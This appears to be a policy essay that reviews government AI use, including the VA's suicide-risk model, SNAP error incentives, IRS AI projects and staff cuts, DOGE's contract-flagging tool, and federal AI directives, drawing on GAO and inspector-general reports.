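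John McCarthy and colleagues evaluated the program in JAMA Network Open in 2021. They compared the patients it selected with patients at slightly lower risk, before and after it began. The selected patients went to more appointments, had more new safety plans (written steps for getting through a crisis), and had fewer recorded suicide attempts. The researchers found no significant effect on deaths. Deaths are rare even in a high-risk group, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and reducing attempts is worthwhile. But the study doesn't support the hope of halving deaths in a year. The program's effect is also limited because it selects only the 0.1 percent of patients at highest risk, and most VA patients who die by suicide are not in that group.

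In 2024 the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women, reported that the model gave weight to being a white man but left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both important risk factors for female veterans. Because most veterans who die by suicide are men, a model trained on past deaths will learn mostly about men, and it can be accurate on average while missing women in danger. The VA revised the model in 2025, adding both factors and removing race and ethnicity.

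In January 2026 the VA's inspector general warned that the department's health service was letting staff use general-purpose AI chat tools in patient care without a formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks to patients. Tyrangiel's check-in would need such a process even more, because it would write to veterans directly rather than assist clinicians. If it missed a sign of distress, staff might never see the mistake and so be unable to report it.

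### Is it enough to beat human error?

Tyrangiel's rule is reasonable but incomplete, because "better" depends on which errors an agency counts, and Congress has just given states a strong reason to count the wrong ones.

Under the 2025 budget law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will have to cover 5 to 15 percent of their SNAP benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. States face no comparable penalty for wrongly refusing eligible families, and Bergh and Rosenbaum note that such refusals don't affect the payment error rate. FRAC observes that a state denying every application would have a payment error rate of zero. An AI system built to lower that rate could outperform human staff on it by demanding more documents and turning away more people. A fair trial would have to give the AI the same kinds of cases that staff handle, and count wrongful denials and abandoned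 applications as well as payment errors.

It would also have to break the results down by group, because a lower overall error rate doesn't help a group whose own rate has gone up. REACH VET shows the need for this with women, and immigrants may be in a similar position with SNAP. The models that Vals AI tested in June met only 51.7 percent of the criteria on citizenship and immigration status. That result rests on six questions, which is too few to support a conclusion, but it is a reason to test further.

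A faulty system also repeats the same mistake in every similar case until somebody notices, which took about two years in Michigan. Caseworkers' mistakes vary, so a family that one caseworker turns down may do better with another.

SNAP applicants can appeal to a state hearing, but they first need to know that the state has decided against them and why. This is the best reason to take the procedural errors in the 44 percent seriously. In fiscal 2023, states sent no notice in 7 percent of the denials and cut-offs that USDA reviewed. If a model helps make the decision, the notice has to give the actual grounds for it in terms the family can dispute, and someone at the agency needs the authority to overrule the software.

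## The record: AI at the IRS and in other agencies

A week before the 2024 presidential election, Tyrangiel went to Washington to find out how the IRS was using AI. In the book excerpt that The Atlantic published in May 2026, he writes that Danny Werfel, then the commissioner, explained why the agency could hardly use AI and then listed the ways it already did. Software that interprets ordinary language was routing callers to the right employee. Other systems helped staff spot complicated tax evasion, and the agency was testing LLMs to help write code. It had also used AI to reorganize the thousands of pages of manuals that phone staff search while a taxpayer waits.

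None of these tools decided what anyone owed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS's AI work, even fraud-detection models typically give a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue an audit. In 2024, Tyrangiel had said he wanted something close to this.

### Rewriting the old code

The IRS keeps individuals' tax records in a database called the Individual Master File. Its original software is about 60 years old and is written in COBOL and assembly code, which fewer programmers know each year. Tyrangiel calls AI's help in translating this software the most impressive item on Werfel's list. But when he interviewed Kaschit Pandya, then the chief technology officer, Pandya described mostly human work. The rewrite began in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and covered 2 million lines of code. A programmer who knew the old code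 sat beside a colleague and explained what each part did, and the colleague wrote the same logic in a modern language. By November 2024 the new version was 90 percent complete.

Pandya expected AI to bring the big savings on the next job, the equally large master file for businesses. An LLM reads the old code, extracts its logic and produces a rough draft that programmers build on. He said AI was doing in days what had taken months on the individual file. That comparison covers only part of the job, because programmers still have to turn the draft into working software and test it.

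His other example was documentation, the notes that programmers are supposed to keep on their code. AI could save each developer two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Across 500 to 1,000 developers, that equals 25 to 50 full-time jobs. IT jobs at the IRS have shrunk by 16 percent since the second Trump administration began, according to figures from the agency's inspector general that FedScoop reported, so this saving would replace less than a third of the lost hours.

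Werfel told Tyrangiel that a bureaucracy like his moves in "five-degree turns". The law gave him little choice, because the rewrite could not interrupt tax filing or any of the 400 processes that depend on the master file. Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, was setting up a new system and had no existing users to disrupt. The IRS work that impressed Tyrangiel was slow, and its managers kept it quiet to avoid political attention. In 2024, Tyrangiel had proposed almost the opposite approach, in which a president would announce a huge goal with a deadline.

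### The cuts of 2025

Werfel resigned on Inauguration Day. The IRS had two commissioners, five acting commissioners and a chief executive during 2025, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the official who represents taxpayers inside the agency. Its staff fell from about 102,000 to 74,000. Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that the total is still in line with historical levels, but that the cuts came quickly and included many experienced employees.

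In March 2025 the IRS told GAO that it had paused its modernization programs. The chief technology officer's AI team was supporting 11 projects in January. By May the team had lost half its staff, and the agency paused or suspended support for 10 of the 11. By September the IRS had also retired two similar AI tools for modernizing old code, though GAO does not say whether either was the one for the business file.

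The agency had also changed its plan for the old code. In *Letter from Gwen S. Moore and Suzan K. DelBene*, the two House Democrats write that congressional staff heard at a May 2025 briefing that the IRS was giving up on modernizing the code and would maintain the old systems instead. The letter's complaint that the AI could do its task reliably only half the time is probably out of date, because coding models have improved so much since then.

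Werfel views the change more favorably. In *Former IRS Commissioner* (2026), an article for Fortune, he calls using AI to maintain the old code a "smarter opportunity" than replacing it, and less risky. He may be right, since the shortage of COBOL experts matters less if a model can explain COBOL to a programmer who never learned it. But the agency would still have to connect its newer systems to the old ones, which Tyrangiel says is a common reason callers wait on hold.

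GAO's audit gives the fullest account of what remained of the IRS's AI work. In June 2025 the agency listed 126 active AI use cases, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development. The research unit that did much of the AI work had lost 63 people who worked on AI full or part time. The team that oversees AI across the agency had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace the ones it had lost.

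The IRS's records were also poor. GAO found at least one problem in each of 62 inventory entries, and more than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit. The IRS recorded how well models performed technically but didn't measure whether they helped the agency meet its goals. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to start measuring outcomes.

### Service since the cuts

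Werfel writes that in the earlier period the IRS used AI on its taxpayer hotline to answer common questions and route harder ones, and that response times fell from 28 minutes to three within a year. The IRS was also hiring thousands of phone staff with new money from Congress, so the drop can't all be credited to AI. The National Taxpayer Advocate says short waits also kept staff from other work. In the 2023 filing season, phone staff spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls, time in which they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases.

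The 2026 filing season went better than many people expected. The IRS processed about 139 million individual returns, 98 percent of them filed electronically, and most people got their refunds without trouble. The National Taxpayer Advocate credits better technology above all, along with stable leadership in the unit that runs the season. The season is the strongest evidence that a smaller IRS can do its job, but most of that technology is electronic filing and direct deposit, which the agency had been expanding for years before LLMs.

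People who needed to reach an employee did worse. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026) reported that phone staff answered 21 percent of calls during the filing season, down from 25 percent the year before, and that the average hold time rose from 8 minutes to 14. Staff answered only 19 percent of calls on the line for people whose returns the agency had stopped over suspected identity theft. These callers have to prove who they are before they get their refunds, so a better answer to a general tax question wouldn't help them much.

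An AI service of the kind Tyrangiel described might still handle some of the work. The IRS's voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from 5 million in 2024, but a session count doesn't measure whether people got answers. In March 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, typed 53 search terms into the chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed. TIGTA reports in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) that the chatbot failed to recognize or adequately respond to 44 of them and sometimes returned computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

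The chatbot gives answers that staff wrote in advance, so its failures aren't evidence against LLMs. If anything, they help Tyrangiel's case, since a language model would have little trouble recognizing "debit card", one of the terms the chatbot failed to recognize. The IRS says it has since fixed the faulty responses. Tyrangiel should worry more that the agency had no performance measures for the chatbot. After each session the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped, but nobody at the IRS collected or read their answers. An agency that works this way could install a much better system, or a worse one, without knowing it.

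Human advice at the IRS is not a high standard for AI to beat either. TIGTA's inspectors made surprise visits to the agency's walk-in centers and asked staff general questions about tax law. *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* (Cohn, 2026) reports that staff gave incorrect advice in nearly half of the visits. In one scenario, the inspector posed as a newlywed whose joint refund the IRS might take for a spouse's old tax debt. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that staff got this question wrong 20 times. The inspectors asked only three questions, so nearly half is not an error rate for all IRS advice. It still supports Tyrangiel's argument from human error better than his food-benefit figure does, because here the answers were wrong. The obvious next test is to ask a current AI model with access to the IRS's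 manuals the same questions, but nobody has published one.

### The forecast about tax returns

In March 2024, Tyrangiel predicted that AI would do people's taxes at the big preparation services within three years, so the forecast isn't due until March 2027. TurboTax and H&R Block already had AI assistants when he made it, but it remained to be seen whether AI would prepare returns in addition to answering questions about them.

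The wording makes the forecast hard to judge. Tax software has long calculated what people owe by applying fixed rules, and a company can add a model to process documents and generate questions for the user while the old software still does the arithmetic. The forecast was fairly safe if that counts as AI doing the taxes, but the companies have good reason to hold back if the model has to calculate the tax itself. Werfel writes that in much of tax administration even a low hallucination rate "can create unacceptable risk". This is much more cautious than Tyrangiel's remark to PBS that an LLM was "perfect" for questions about tax exemptions.

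The government has partly tried Tyrangiel's related idea of a central system to spare people the expense of filing taxes. In March 2024 the IRS opened Direct File, a free online filing service, to eligible taxpayers in 12 states. It guided people through their returns with fixed rules and needed no LLM, but it did depend on political support, and the Trump administration dropped it before the 2026 filing season.

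### Directives and inventories

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. The memos replaced the Biden administration's guidance and gave agencies until December to revise their policies. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, broadly those in which AI plays a main part in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the effects of these uses and manage their risks.

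OMB also strongly encouraged agencies to recruit and keep people with technical skills. An indefinite hiring freeze hindered this at the IRS, and a government-wide rule allowed one new employee for every four who left. The IRS had been able to hire data scientists directly, but it couldn't use that authority during the freeze.

Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI use cases every year. In the inventory due in January 2026, the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, reported 129 use cases, up from 54 in the 2024 edition. Most of the increase came from outside the IRS, where the count rose from 5 to 68, while the IRS's own count rose from 49 to 61. FedScoop, however, attributes much of the increase to the IRS.

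Some of that jump probably reflects better reporting. At the IRS, 43 projects that began before August 2022 entered the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Definitions also change. The government told agencies to count every regression model, a common statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024. The public list also leaves out sensitive projects and some research, which is why the IRS had 126 use cases internally but GAO published details of only 57.

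The larger problem is that use cases vary widely in scope. A meeting-summary tool counts as one, and so can a system that helps choose which taxpayers to audit. GAO found one audit-selection entry that covered three separate applications in different parts of the agency. A rising count therefore doesn't show how many people the tools affect, how often they are wrong or whether they save money. It also doesn't show that AI work is healthy, since the IRS's public total rose in the year the agency lost much of its AI staff.

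By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to a report covered in Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026). Adoption has continued despite the cuts, and oversight hasn't kept up.

### What DOGE did

DOGE used AI mainly to look for things to cut. ProPublica found that a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to flag contracts for cancellation. The tool read only the opening part of each document. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. A person who knew the contracts would have caught such errors at once, but the tool was meant to save people from having to read the contracts.

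Between February and June 2025, DOGE and Treasury officials repeatedly asked IRS staff to justify individual contracts. Some questions were hard to answer because the procurement staff who knew the details had left. The IRS canceled the contract for one of its AI translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for the tool. Staff who used it said it handled tax terms better than the tool that remained.

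DOGE also wanted agencies' data. A March 2025 executive order, with the stated aim of ending "information silos", required agencies to give officials chosen by the president access to unclassified records across the government. In April the IRS agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities. Data integration was the part of Tyrangiel's proposal with the best precedent, but the government pursued it here for a purpose unrelated to improving service.

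In some respects DOGE was the crash program that Tyrangiel had called for in 2024. It had a president's backing, outside technologists and little patience for procurement. But it is an unfair test of his proposal, because DOGE set out to shrink the government, while he wanted to improve its services. It still shows that the power to move fast makes it easier to bypass the people who would notice a mistake.

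### What to conclude from DOGE

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that DOGE's failures aren't a reason to reject AI in government, because another administration could use the same technology for better ends. The IRS record gives them some support. Most of the projects on the chief technology officer's list stopped because the agency lacked people and contracts, which is little evidence of whether the tools worked. But a future administration would first have to rebuild the teams that this one lost.

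Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, argue that tying AI to job cuts hurt its adoption. Part of Pandya's job was explaining AI to the employees it would affect, and he told Tyrangiel that he assured them the aim was to broaden their skills. That assurance is harder to believe after a quarter of the workforce has left. Still, one official told GAO that interest in AI tools and demand for AI training had grown at the IRS. The damage that GAO documents came more from losing people who already knew how to build the systems than from staff reluctance.

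Pahlka's view that rules and procurement have to change first looks stronger after 2025. About 80 percent of the IRS's use cases involved contractors. The procurement office lost more than 40 percent of its staff between May and June, while Treasury began requiring secretary-level approval for every new contract. Licenses for one platform that supports several AI projects had to be renewed every six months, and staff had to justify them again each time.

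Treasury's chief information officer, who was also DOGE's official at the IRS, wanted the agency to buy more commercial AI products that had already passed a government security review, instead of commissioning its own. That is a sensible way around slow procurement, and IRS researchers agreed it could work with the right controls. But he hadn't asked the agency's AI oversight team whether a new code tool he favored would duplicate existing work. The IRS already had at least six AI projects for extracting data from paper tax forms, spread over five business units.

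Critics also fear that fast adoption leaves nobody accountable. The IRS suspended its central reviews of AI projects in March 2025 and left oversight to the units using the AI. It restored independent review in February 2026, but only for high-impact uses. GAO found that the internal inventory omitted several AI tools that help investigators build criminal cases. The agency's own reviewers therefore didn't know about these tools, and taxpayers can hardly challenge them. Investigators said the rules had been unclear and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

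Officials who favor speed can reply that delay also does harm, since so many callers never reach anyone. In August 2025 Treasury's chief information officer told IT staff across the department to start using approved AI tools immediately. TIGTA (2025) reported that the department's leaders expect AI to help make up for the staff cuts and to improve tax collection.

That is plausible for routine processing. Enforcement is harder, because its models are trained on the results of past audits. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer auditors the agency will have less training data, especially when tax laws change and people respond in new ways. One model for choosing which returns to audit may never be used, because the program may no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.
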